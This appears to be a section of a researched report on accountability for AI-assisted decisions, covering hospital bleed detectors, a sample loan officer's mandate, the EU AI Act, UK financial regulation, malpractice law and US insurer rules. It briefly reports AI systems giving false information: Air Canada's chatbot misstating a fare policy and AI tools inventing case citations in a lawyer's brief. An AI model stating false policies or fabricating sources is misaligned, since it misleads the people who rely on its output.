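| Decision | The signed report | The reading rules | Showing "no bleed" results | The flagging threshold | Whether to buy the tool | The "no bleed" output |
| Identifiable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a body | By version |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over its product | No, it advises | No |
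| Competence | Yes | Yes | Through its staff | Yes | Varies by member | Weak on thin bleeds |
| Evidence | Has the scan, may not know the tool's weaknesses | If she asks for it | If it counts misses | Own tests, few local data | What others submit | The scan only |
| Time | Depends on the shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to refuse | Yes | If the hospital listens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
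| Something to lose | Licence, job | Licence, post | Money, reputation | Money, clearance to sell | Very little | Nothing |

The hospital is the best owner of the choice to put "no bleed" on the radiologist's screen. The only criterion it may not meet is evidence, and it could fix that by counting missed bleeds. An institution can own a decision because the law treats it as a person, and most philosophers accept that it can also have moral duties. Porter and colleagues add that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members, so the hospital still has to say which of its members will speak to the patient.

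The radiologist can own her report if she had a manageable shift and somebody had told her about thin bleeds. Otherwise she is easy to punish but doesn't meet the conditions that would let her explain her report. The head of radiology is in a similar position if the hospital bought the tool over her objections and told her to write rules for its use. The developer can own the tool's threshold but not the use of the tool to rule out bleeds, because it had advised against that use and could not prevent it.

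An ethics committee makes a poor owner, even though it exists to think about such matters. It lacks authority and the power to refuse, and it has almost nothing to lose. A hospital could change this by giving the committee a veto and holding it accountable for how it uses it, but few members would probably want the job on those terms.

An AI system is not a valid owner, and better performance would not make it one. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because these systems cannot choose to act otherwise. A company also cannot transfer its own responsibility to an AI system. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Li and colleagues recount that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument.

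### Accepting the role

If several people each fall a little short of being a valid owner, perhaps one of them could become the owner by volunteering. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they are, much as a person acquires an obligation by making a promise. The obvious objection is that a declaration alone cannot create responsibility, since a passer-by would not become responsible for the missed bleed by announcing that he was.

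Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, answers the objection by arguing that the responsibility already existed. He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive off. He owes the family an acknowledgement and an account of what he did. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and holds that a person has it, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

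His supporting argument comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to act on still gives us reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit someone, answering to the family is part of the next best thing.

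With AI, many people satisfy both parts of the condition. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The software engineer and the car's owner are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's contribution doesn't excuse the other's. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This is also a problem, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and arbitrary to single somebody out. A volunteer resolves this by giving the others permission to turn to her.

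This makes sense of the head CT case, where the developer, the hospital, the head of radiology and the radiologist all contributed, and all had duties to guard against missed bleeds. If the head of radiology says "ask me", the patient no longer has to chase four parties. But her offer settles only who answers. It does not give her the tool's error record or the power to switch off the display, and if she has neither, she can explain little and change nothing. It also does not make her blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, and the others remain answerable too. People who volunteer also tend to be generous or junior. A junior doctor who accepts under pressure could become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Accepting the role can therefore determine which of the people who meet the other conditions becomes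 the owner, but it cannot replace those conditions.

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap for a volunteer to fill. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) argues against both the pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it, on the grounds that moral responsibility is flexible enough to take in new technologies. The best reply is that there are several gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes four: a lack of people to blame, of people who can explain a decision to those it affects, of people who can explain it to the public, and of people who feel bound to prevent harm. Tigard could be right that somebody is always responsible in one of these senses, while a gap remains in another. In the SCHUFA case, for example, the woman knew which bank had refused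 her but could not get an explanation.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, instead challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He is right about the word, but Königs could drop "gap" and keep his position. A stronger reply is that an unexplained decision is hard to correct. The SCHUFA applicant, for instance, could not show whether the data she disputed was the reason she was refused the loan. Königs's optimism is more convincing about blame. If a hospital explains a missed bleed, pays compensation and fixes its procedure, the patient may lose little if nobody was at fault.

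In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some of the gaps. He considers choices in which every option wrongs or fails someone, such as a doctor's choice between two patients who both need the last intensive-care bed. People can pretend that such a choice is not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the result. As a review in Jotwell explains, handing it to another person concentrates the psychological and moral burden on a few individuals. Handing it to a machine avoids this, provided we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the outcome. Danaher's argument would not cover the missed bleed, because the patient was either bleeding or not, and a correct answer would have wronged no one.

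Even for tragic choices, the argument supports relieving the doctor at the bedside more than it supports leaving the decision without an owner. Someone still has to decide whether the software ranks patients by their chance of survival, the years of life they could gain or how long they have waited. The hospital's board could choose the method in advance, so that no doctor has to choose between two patients. The board could then explain the method to the family of a patient who did not get a bed and answer their questions.

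## How does an organisation give a user the mandate to decide?

An employer can give a user the power to change a decision, and the time and information to use that power, through a *mandate*. This is a written authorisation for a named user to make a stated class of decisions with a given AI system and to answer for them. A user who only volunteers to answer for a decision does not gain the power to change it.

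### Permission, orders and authority

Many people who use AI at work have no mandate to decide. A bank might give all its staff access to a chatbot. A cashier who pastes a loan application into it and asks for an opinion has permission to use the tool, but nobody has authorised her to lend money.

Other staff have no choice about using a system. The American bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to relay refusals from underwriting software and could do little to change them. Managers sometimes call such a requirement "mandating" a tool, which is confusing because being ordered to use a system is different from being authorised to decide with it.

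An organisation can require a user to consult an AI and still leave the decision to her. A bank may require a loan officer to run every application through its scoring software but let her lend to someone the software would refuse. Compulsory use undermines ownership only when it also stops the user from acting on her own judgement. The American Medical Association takes roughly this position on liability when an employer compels doctors to use AI.

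These users differ in what happens if they reject the output. If the cashier rejects it, nothing happens, because she had no decision to make. If one of the bankers rejects it, the applicant generally still doesn't get the loan. If the authorised loan officer rejects it, the applicant gets the loan.

### What a mandate has to specify

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a one-page "agent charter" for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents. The charter lists the agent's purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, success metrics and shutdown procedure. It is a sensible starting point, although Koch and Wellbrock have not tested it in companies. But it mainly describes the software, and a mandate has to describe a person's authority over that software. It has no entry for a deputy, an expiry date or the time a reviewer needs.

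A mandate should name the version of the system, because what a user knows about its mistakes may not hold for the next version. It should also state the class of decisions it covers and the limits of that class, so that she knows which cases are hers to decide. Her overrides should take effect without anyone's approval, and overriding should take no more work than agreeing.

The mandate should set a minimum time for each case and a maximum number of cases a day. Its escalation rule should name the person who must take a difficult case, or the case may come back to the user. She also needs a deputy with the same training, because applications will keep arriving when she is ill and somebody will deal with them, trained or not. The expiry date forces the organisation to check from time to time that the rest of the mandate is still accurate.

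The record has to show what the user saw and decided. It is of little use if software can sign in as the user. Koch and Wellbrock advise giving each agent its own identity, and cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity.

### A loan officer's mandate

The mandate below is for Ruth Hallam, an invented loan officer at an invented British bank. Her software, LoanScore, scores each applicant and recommends refusing anyone below a threshold.

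| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Ruth Hallam, loan officer |
| System | LoanScore version 4.2, with a threshold of 620 |
| Decisions | Approving or refusing unsecured personal loans |
| Limits | Loans of £1,000 to £15,000. No business loans. No use of the score for any other purpose |
| Override | Hallam may decide against the recommendation, and her decision takes effect at once. She gives full reasons whether she agrees or disagrees |
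| Time | At least 20 minutes per application, and at most 18 applications a day |
| Escalation | Suspected fraud, applicants she knows and apparent software faults go to Joan Petrie, head of consumer lending, who replies within two working days and can suspend LoanScore |
| Record | Documents read, provisional decision, recommendation, final decision, reasons, start and finish times |
| Appeals | Lorna Pike, appeals officer, who can approve the loan |
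| Deputy | Imran Sadiq, who has the same training and works to the same terms |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if Hallam changes post or the bank changes the version or threshold |
| Issued by | Joan Petrie, who answers for these terms |

In January 2027 a self-employed plasterer applies to borrow £8,000 over four years to repair his roof. Hallam reads his bank statements, tax return and credit report before she opens the recommendation. He has about £2,100 a month after tax and spends £1,850 of it on living costs and existing debts. Repayments of about £200 would leave him £50 a month, but the bank's rules require £100, so she records a provisional refusal.

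She then opens LoanScore's output, which gives a score of 574, recommends refusal and lists a missed car-finance payment as the main factor. Hallam signs off a refusal and gives her reasons. Judging by the record, the output was not decisive, because she had already reached the same result. Over several hundred applications, the bank could count how often she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction.

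The refusal letter says that the repayments would leave him too little to live on, names the credit agency that supplied the report, and tells him how to appeal. He gets a copy of the report and finds that the car finance, at £120 a month, belongs to a previous tenant of his flat. He sends proof to Pike. Without that debt he would have about £170 a month to spare, so she approves the loan.

Hallam owned the refusal. She could explain it, she had the power to decide differently, and the bank could discipline her if she had been careless. She was not at fault, because nothing in the report looked wrong. She and LoanScore agreed, but that did not protect against this error, because both had relied on the same report.

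British law gives people a right to contest a significant decision if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Hallam was meaningfully involved, so the plasterer would probably not have that right. If the bank had left appeals out of the mandate, he would have had to use its general complaints procedure and then perhaps the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

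### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a mandate. It classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

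Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Much of this duty falls on the developer, who has to design the system to make such oversight possible. If LoanScore had no way to record an approval that went against its recommendation, the bank could not fix that by training Hallam.

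These articles would back several lines of her mandate, particularly the power to override. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify a workload, and neither article requires a deputy or an expiry date. The requirement on automation bias is also weak, because neither article makes the deployer test its reviewers with known errors.

A larger difference is that the Act does not require an overseer to own any decision. A bank could assign oversight to an engineer who monitors LoanScore's error rate and can switch the system off, but never sees an application. She might satisfy both articles and still be unable to tell the plasterer why the bank refused him.

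These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The later date probably covers medical devices such as the bleed detector. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the duties were delayed partly so that technical standards and guidelines could be ready first.

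### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business. Each has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can penalise the executive, but it must show that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

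Hallam is too junior to be a senior manager, so the regime would apply to an executive above her. If LoanScore wrongly refused hundreds of applicants and the bank broke a rule as a result, the regulator would ask what that executive had done to prevent it. Mandates like Hallam's would be useful evidence that the executive had taken reasonable steps, provided the bank had kept to them.

It may be unclear which executive that is. The regime does not require a dedicated manager for AI, so the job often falls to the chief of operations, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*. The recruitment firm FD Capital, in *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, argues that accountability follows the statements managers already have, so it is spread among them. At Hallam's bank, one executive might answer for technology, another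 for lending and a third for risk. All three statements could be accurate without specifying who decides whether LoanScore's error rate is acceptable. The bank could add that decision to one of the statements.

The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), say the regime already covers AI. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted more detail and questioned FCA and Bank of England officials in October 2025 (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Its report in January 2026 concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers.

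The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the committee's charge that they were waiting to see what happened (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach*, 2026). In July, the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance, found the existing framework still fit for purpose. It left the senior managers regime unchanged, but the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

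The FCA published its guidance on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice, and one of its three themes is governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA set out its approach to AI agents and reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

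The FCA has been clear about who is accountable, but less clear about how much a manager must do. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* explains why this is hard to settle for generative AI and agents, whose outputs vary with each interaction and come faster than people can check them. Regulators can apply a standard of reasonable steps to new technology without writing new rules, but a manager may find out what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. The uncertainty should be smaller for LoanScore, because the bank can test a fixed version on past applications before anyone relies on it.

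### How mandates fail

A mandate that is sound when Petrie signs it can be worthless three months later. Suppose Hallam moves to the mortgage team in March. Her replacement has no login yet, so he uses hers. The bank's records now attribute his refusals to Hallam, although he has no mandate and perhaps no training. An expiry clause prevents this only if recording her move in the bank's personnel system also closes her access to the lending system the same day.

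Software updates are harder to notice. Hallam has learned that version 4.2 is too harsh on people with irregular incomes, and she corrects for it. The developer's fix, version 4.3, is too lenient on the same group. If she keeps correcting in the old direction, she will approve loans that people cannot repay. A supplier that runs the software on its own servers may install the update overnight, so the bank's contract should require notice. The bank's own changes also matter, since raising the threshold from 620 to 640 would produce more refusals from the same version. Koch and Wellbrock recommend formal change management for an agent's prompts, tools and sources of information as well as its model.

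Another department may also start using LoanScore for a decision that nobody mandated, such as cutting overdrafts, because it ranks customers by risk. Nobody has tested it for that purpose, and no named person reads the customer's file first. Hallam's mandate forbids this use, but the other department has probably never seen it, so the bank needs to control access to the scores as well. In the EU, an organisation that repurposes a general tool, such as a chatbot, for a high-risk use can also take on the developer's duties under the AI Act.

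The mandate probably fails most often when the queue is too long. A colleague leaves, and Hallam's share rises from 18 applications a day to 45. At 20 minutes each, these would take 15 hours. If she works seven and a half hours and gives 18 of them the full 20 minutes, she has just over three minutes for each of the other 27. She will probably begin to accept the recommendation on most of these. Her mandate allows her to stop at 18, but she may not feel able to while customers are waiting. The lending system should therefore stop sending her applications when she reaches the limit. If Petrie removes the limit to clear the queue, Petrie becomes a better owner of the extra 27 decisions than Hallam, because Petrie has chosen to let the software settle them.

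### What the organisation keeps

Even when the mandate works, Hallam owns only her decisions on individual applications. The bank chose LoanScore, set the threshold and decided that borrowers must have £100 a month to spare. If the plasterer asks why the figure is not £50, whoever set it has to answer for the bank. Petrie owns the terms of the mandate, so it is her mistake if 20 minutes is too short to read a self-employed applicant's accounts.

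The bank also has to look for problems that no loan officer could see. If LoanScore scored self-employed people lower than employees with the same means, Hallam might not notice at 18 applications a day. The bank could find the pattern by comparing thousands of cases, and only the bank has the records to do this.

Legal exposure stays mostly with the organisation too. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaches it will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Banks can try to recover some of their costs from developers. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's report of a discussion held by the research programme AI Singapore, describes banks negotiating terms with developers because the banks are directly liable for failures and bias in AI systems. It adds that laws on unfair contract terms limit how much risk a contract can shift.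 Such a contract also does not change whom the customer can pursue, and Air Canada could not avoid liability by blaming its chatbot.

If a bank wrote into the mandate that Hallam is responsible for all outcomes of LoanScore, it would still have its duties to customers and regulators. The clause would only give the bank a reason to discipline her for a threshold she did not set.

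## What does a clinician or other licensed professional answer for?

A loan officer's mandate comes from her employer, which can change or withdraw it. A radiologist also needs a licence, which a public body grants and her hospital cannot change. That makes her a *regulated decision-holder*, someone who is answerable for a class of decisions by law or under a licence.

### What a licence adds

A doctor must pass examinations and train under supervision before she gets a licence, so a patient has some evidence of her competence. Once she treats the patient, she owes him a duty of her own, whatever her contract with the hospital says. If a manager told her to sign 50 reports without opening the scans, she could not defend herself to the regulator by saying she had followed instructions. She must also meet a standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in her field would do,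 so she cannot decide for herself how much care is enough.

Insurance, which hospitals and some governments require, can pay a patient more than the clinician could afford. It also reduces the clinician's own financial loss, so her licence may be the most important thing she can lose. A radiologist who loses her licence cannot simply move to another hospital, whereas a loan officer dismissed by one bank can apply to another.

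A licence therefore helps with several of the conditions for valid ownership. It identifies the doctor on a public register, shows that she is competent, gives her part of the authority she needs and gives her something to lose. It doesn't give her evidence about a particular AI tool, time to read the scan or the practical power to refuse an output, which depend on her employer and the developer. The Cigna doctors had licences and still spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

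The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, holds that an AI system cannot have a physician's licence. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a November 2026 policy to that effect. However, pilots in Utah already let AI systems issue or renew some prescriptions.

### Following or rejecting an output

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, such as a doctor whose care falls below the accepted standard and injures a patient. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to doctors who use AI. They considered whether the software recommends usual or unusual care, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The table gives the probable legal result in each of the eight cases.

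| The software recommends | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and is right | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
| Usual care, and is wrong | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, and is right | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Unusual care, and is wrong | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and the software recommends 40 mg for a patient. If the doctor prescribes 40 mg and it is too much, she harms the patient and is probably liable, because a competent colleague would have prescribed 10 mg. If she prescribes 10 mg and the patient needs 40 mg, she also harms him but is probably not liable, because her colleagues would have done the same.

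In both cases her liability depends on whether she gave the usual care. Whether the software was right affects only whether the patient gets hurt. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way for a doctor to use AI was to confirm what she already meant to do. This protects patients from strange recommendations but also discourages doctors from acting on those that would improve on usual care. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price, Gerke and Cohen also urged doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

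The scheme fits treatment choices better than it fits the missed bleed. Usual care for a head CT is a careful reading, so a court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the blood. If so, the software's "no bleed" message would not excuse the radiologist who missed it. If the software had flagged a possible bleed and she had dismissed it, the flag would probably become evidence against her. She therefore gets little legal protection from agreeing with the software and takes a risk by disagreeing. Mock-jury studies have tested whether ordinary people judge doctors as the scheme predicts.

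The scheme also covers only liability, so a doctor whom it protects may still owe the patient an explanation.

### When using AI becomes usual care

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains two English cases that show how courts deal with changes in what counts as usual care. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had given him no relaxant drugs and nobody had restrained him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The doctor was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what he did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one.

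Courts have used this power when doctors failed to use available technology. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor did not send a man back to hospital although he was still unwell days after a head injury, and he turned out to have a bleed. The court found the decision indefensible because, although the chance of a bleed had been small, the possible harm was very serious and a hospital could easily have checked for one. A patient could make a similar argument against a hospital that owned a good bleed detector and did not switch it on.

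Froomkin and colleagues predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would require doctors to use a machine in areas of diagnosis where it was demonstrably better than they were. The American trade press now treats this as a practical concern. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) tells doctors that the standard of care may come to include AI, and Physicians Practice (2026) discusses when not using it becomes the liability. Under the 2019 scheme, a doctor who rejected a correct but unusual recommendation would lose her protection if following the software had become usual practice.

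A radiologist can reduce errors by deferring to software that is more accurate than she is, but she can reduce them further by overruling it when she recognises that it is wrong. Suppose the software reads 95% of scans correctly, she reads 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 scans, the software makes 50 errors and she makes 100. They disagree on 140 scans, and the software is right about 95 of these and she is right about 45. If she always deferred, the hospital would make 50 errors instead of 100. If she could recognise just 15 of the 45 scans on which she was right, and deferred on the rest, it would make 35. In practice, their errors tend to coincide, because a faint bleed is hard for both to see.

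The radiologist can recognise those 15 scans only if she knows something about why the software fails. Berz argues from a similar point that a doctor's duty depends on what a human decision-maker can reasonably grasp and act on, and that better average performance does not by itself create a duty to defer. A better average can also hide systematic harm to a minority group. Berz proposes that a doctor can have a duty to use or rely on an AI tool only if an institution has validated and endorsed it and the doctor has meaningful information about it. Some of that information must be available before anyone adopts the tool, and the rest must accompany each output so that the doctor can interpret it.

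The requirement about each output is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe drugs that they cannot fully explain, because trials have shown whom the drugs help and what side effects they cause. If equally good trials showed that a bleed detector worked for patients like the one being scanned, it would seem odd to excuse a doctor for ignoring it just because its output came without an explanation. But those trials would have to cover the hospital's own scanners and patients. Hospitals differ widely in how many bleeds the same product finds, which suggests that many of them lack such trials.

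Under Berz's framework, those who design, approve and endorse the system take on part of the burden of justification, while the clinician remains the legally accountable decision-maker. Patients have difficulty proving negligence when the hospital and the developer hold the records. Berz argues that if either fails to keep or disclose information it controls, the court may infer that the information would have counted against it. A hospital could not then benefit from failing to record what the software displayed.

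Good records help the doctor too. English judges often rely on clinical guidelines, and Berz notes that a court may infer negligence when a doctor departs from one without explanation. If a guideline recommended an AI tool, a radiologist who overruled the tool would be wise to write down why. The hospital should also ask for her reasons when she agrees with the tool, so that it doesn't discourage overrides.

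### The Alabama heart-screening case

A developer can use a contract to leave the decision with the doctor. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (SC-2022-0847), a wrongful death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

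This outcome has some justification. A company that supplies a screening tool does not examine the patient or know his family history, and a doctor who has examined him and knows that history may have good reason to distrust a normal result. American courts reason similarly about prescription drugs. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor generally does not have to warn the patient.

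That doctrine works only if the warning is adequate. A licensing agreement that states "the doctor decides" gives the doctor authority without evidence about which abnormalities the tool tends to miss. She may never have seen the agreement, because her clinic signed it. The agreement also doesn't establish whether the output was decisive. If doctors at a clinic reassured every patient whom the tool classed as normal, the tool's output determined what happened in those cases, regardless of the agreement.

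A better test would make a developer's protection depend on what it disclosed. If the developer had told the clinic how often the tool missed each condition, and in which patients, it could fairly expect the doctor to take responsibility from then on. If it had withheld this information, it would still be responsible for its part of the failure. The patient signed no agreement with the developer, so it is hard to see why a clause in such an agreement should decide whom his family can sue.

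### Decisions reserved for a licensed person

Some laws bar organisations from giving certain decisions to software. The best-known is California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and applies to health insurers. According to an AMA issue brief (2024), its main rule is that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. The tool must also not replace health professionals' individual decision-making or discriminate, and it must be open to audit. California was the only state to pass such a law in 2024.

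The law restricts refusals but leaves insurers free to automate approvals. Bills in Oklahoma and New York that year drew the same distinction. This seems sensible, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

Other states followed with rules that differ in strength:

| State | Rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (SB 815) | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even in part | September 2025 |
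| Maryland (HB 820) | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity | January 2026 |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | A medical director must personally review the denial and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an insurer can add a quick human check and say that the algorithm was not the only basis. Texas's wording rules out that argument but leaves unclear how much influence makes a decision partly automated. For example, a reviewer might read only the software's summary of a file and then decide for herself. Arizona's rule comes closest to requiring an owner, because it specifies the doctor's duties as well as the limits on the software.

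It is uncertain how these laws would apply to the Cigna denials. A doctor signed each one, so Cigna could have argued that a doctor made the decision. A regulator could answer that nobody exercises independent judgement in 1.2 seconds, but no rule in the table sets a minimum review time. Cigna could also have argued that many of the claims failed because the policy did not cover the test for that diagnosis. The laws deal mainly with medical necessity, so an insurer may avoid them if it can describe a refusal as a matter of what the policy covers.

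Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions independently.

Doctors have pressed for stricter rules on insurers. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review of coverage decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each refusal. It also wants the software audited every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. The audits after changes would serve the same purpose as a mandate that expires when the software changes.

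The 2024 brief is more specific about the reviewer, who should hold an unrestricted licence in the state where the patient would receive the care and belong to the specialty that usually treats the condition. The patient's own doctor should be able to speak to her before she refuses approval. This last requirement might achieve more than the other two, because a reviewer who has to discuss a case needs to have read it. The brief also recommends that insurers publish their approval, denial and appeal rates, which would give outsiders some of the figures missing from the Cigna case.

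The AMA has an interest in these rules because they create work for doctors and give them more say over what insurers pay for. That does not make the rules wrong, but requiring a specialist in every refusal could make patients wait longer for decisions.

### Who pays when the tool fails

The AMA wants doctors to keep control of clinical decisions but not to bear all the liability. It disagrees with the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members can revoke a doctor's licence. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm caused with AI tools, and argued for shared liability. Glenn Cohen, one of the three scholars behind the 2019 scheme, was surprised by how much responsibility the federation placed on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

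In October 2026 the AMA released its own framework for clinical AI liability, which gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from AI harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is beyond their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

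The framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. If a hospital agreed to indemnify the developer of a bleed detector and a court ordered the developer to pay a patient $2 million, the hospital would have to reimburse the developer. The developer would then have little financial reason to fix the fault in the detector, although it is the only party that can.

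In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA says that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. Nashville Medical News reported an earlier AMA policy that whoever requires the use of AI should take on all applicable liability.

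Bettelheim gives two examples of possible errors, and the first supports this protection better than the second. In the first, which legal and medical experts raised, software that sorts patients by urgency misjudges how ill someone is without the doctor in charge knowing. She had no decision to make, so it would be unfair to sue her. In the second, which the AMA raised, software recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the doctor could not have checked what the software used, she has a good defence. But doctors can often open the laboratory results themselves, and a doctor who could have done so in a minute should not escape liability just because the software did not prompt her.

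The phrase "as intended" would also limit the protection. The intended use of some bleed detectors excludes making clinical decisions on the results alone, so a radiologist who relied on a "no bleed" message without reading the scan would not be using such a tool as intended. If the hospital had ordered her to rely on the message, responsibility would pass to the hospital under the rule on compulsory use. The case is harder if the hospital requires nothing in writing but gives her so many scans that she can finish only by relying on the message.

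A patient could have nobody to sue if a state protected doctors in this way and its courts let developers rely on clauses like the one in Alabama. Required insurance would not help, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. A law that protects the doctor should therefore make another party liable for the same harm.

Hospitals and device makers have mostly responded by discussing who should monitor the software. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, because the systems are often too opaque for hospitals to find their flaws. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

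The hospitals have a point about finding the cause of an error, but they can count errors without knowing what caused them. Only the hospital can compare the software's output with what later happened to its patients. The developer can combine counts from many hospitals and find a weakness that no single hospital would notice. AdvaMed's objection is reasonable for a low-risk product, but not for software that helps decide whether a patient with a head injury goes home. The FDA is considering a new framework, but the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device, and much of the AI in hospitals does not.

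### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI system invented. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on each filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. She cannot pass this duty to the software or to the colleague who used it.

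State courts take a similar view. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but did not reread it before filing. The court fined him $10,000 and held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the invented quotations either.

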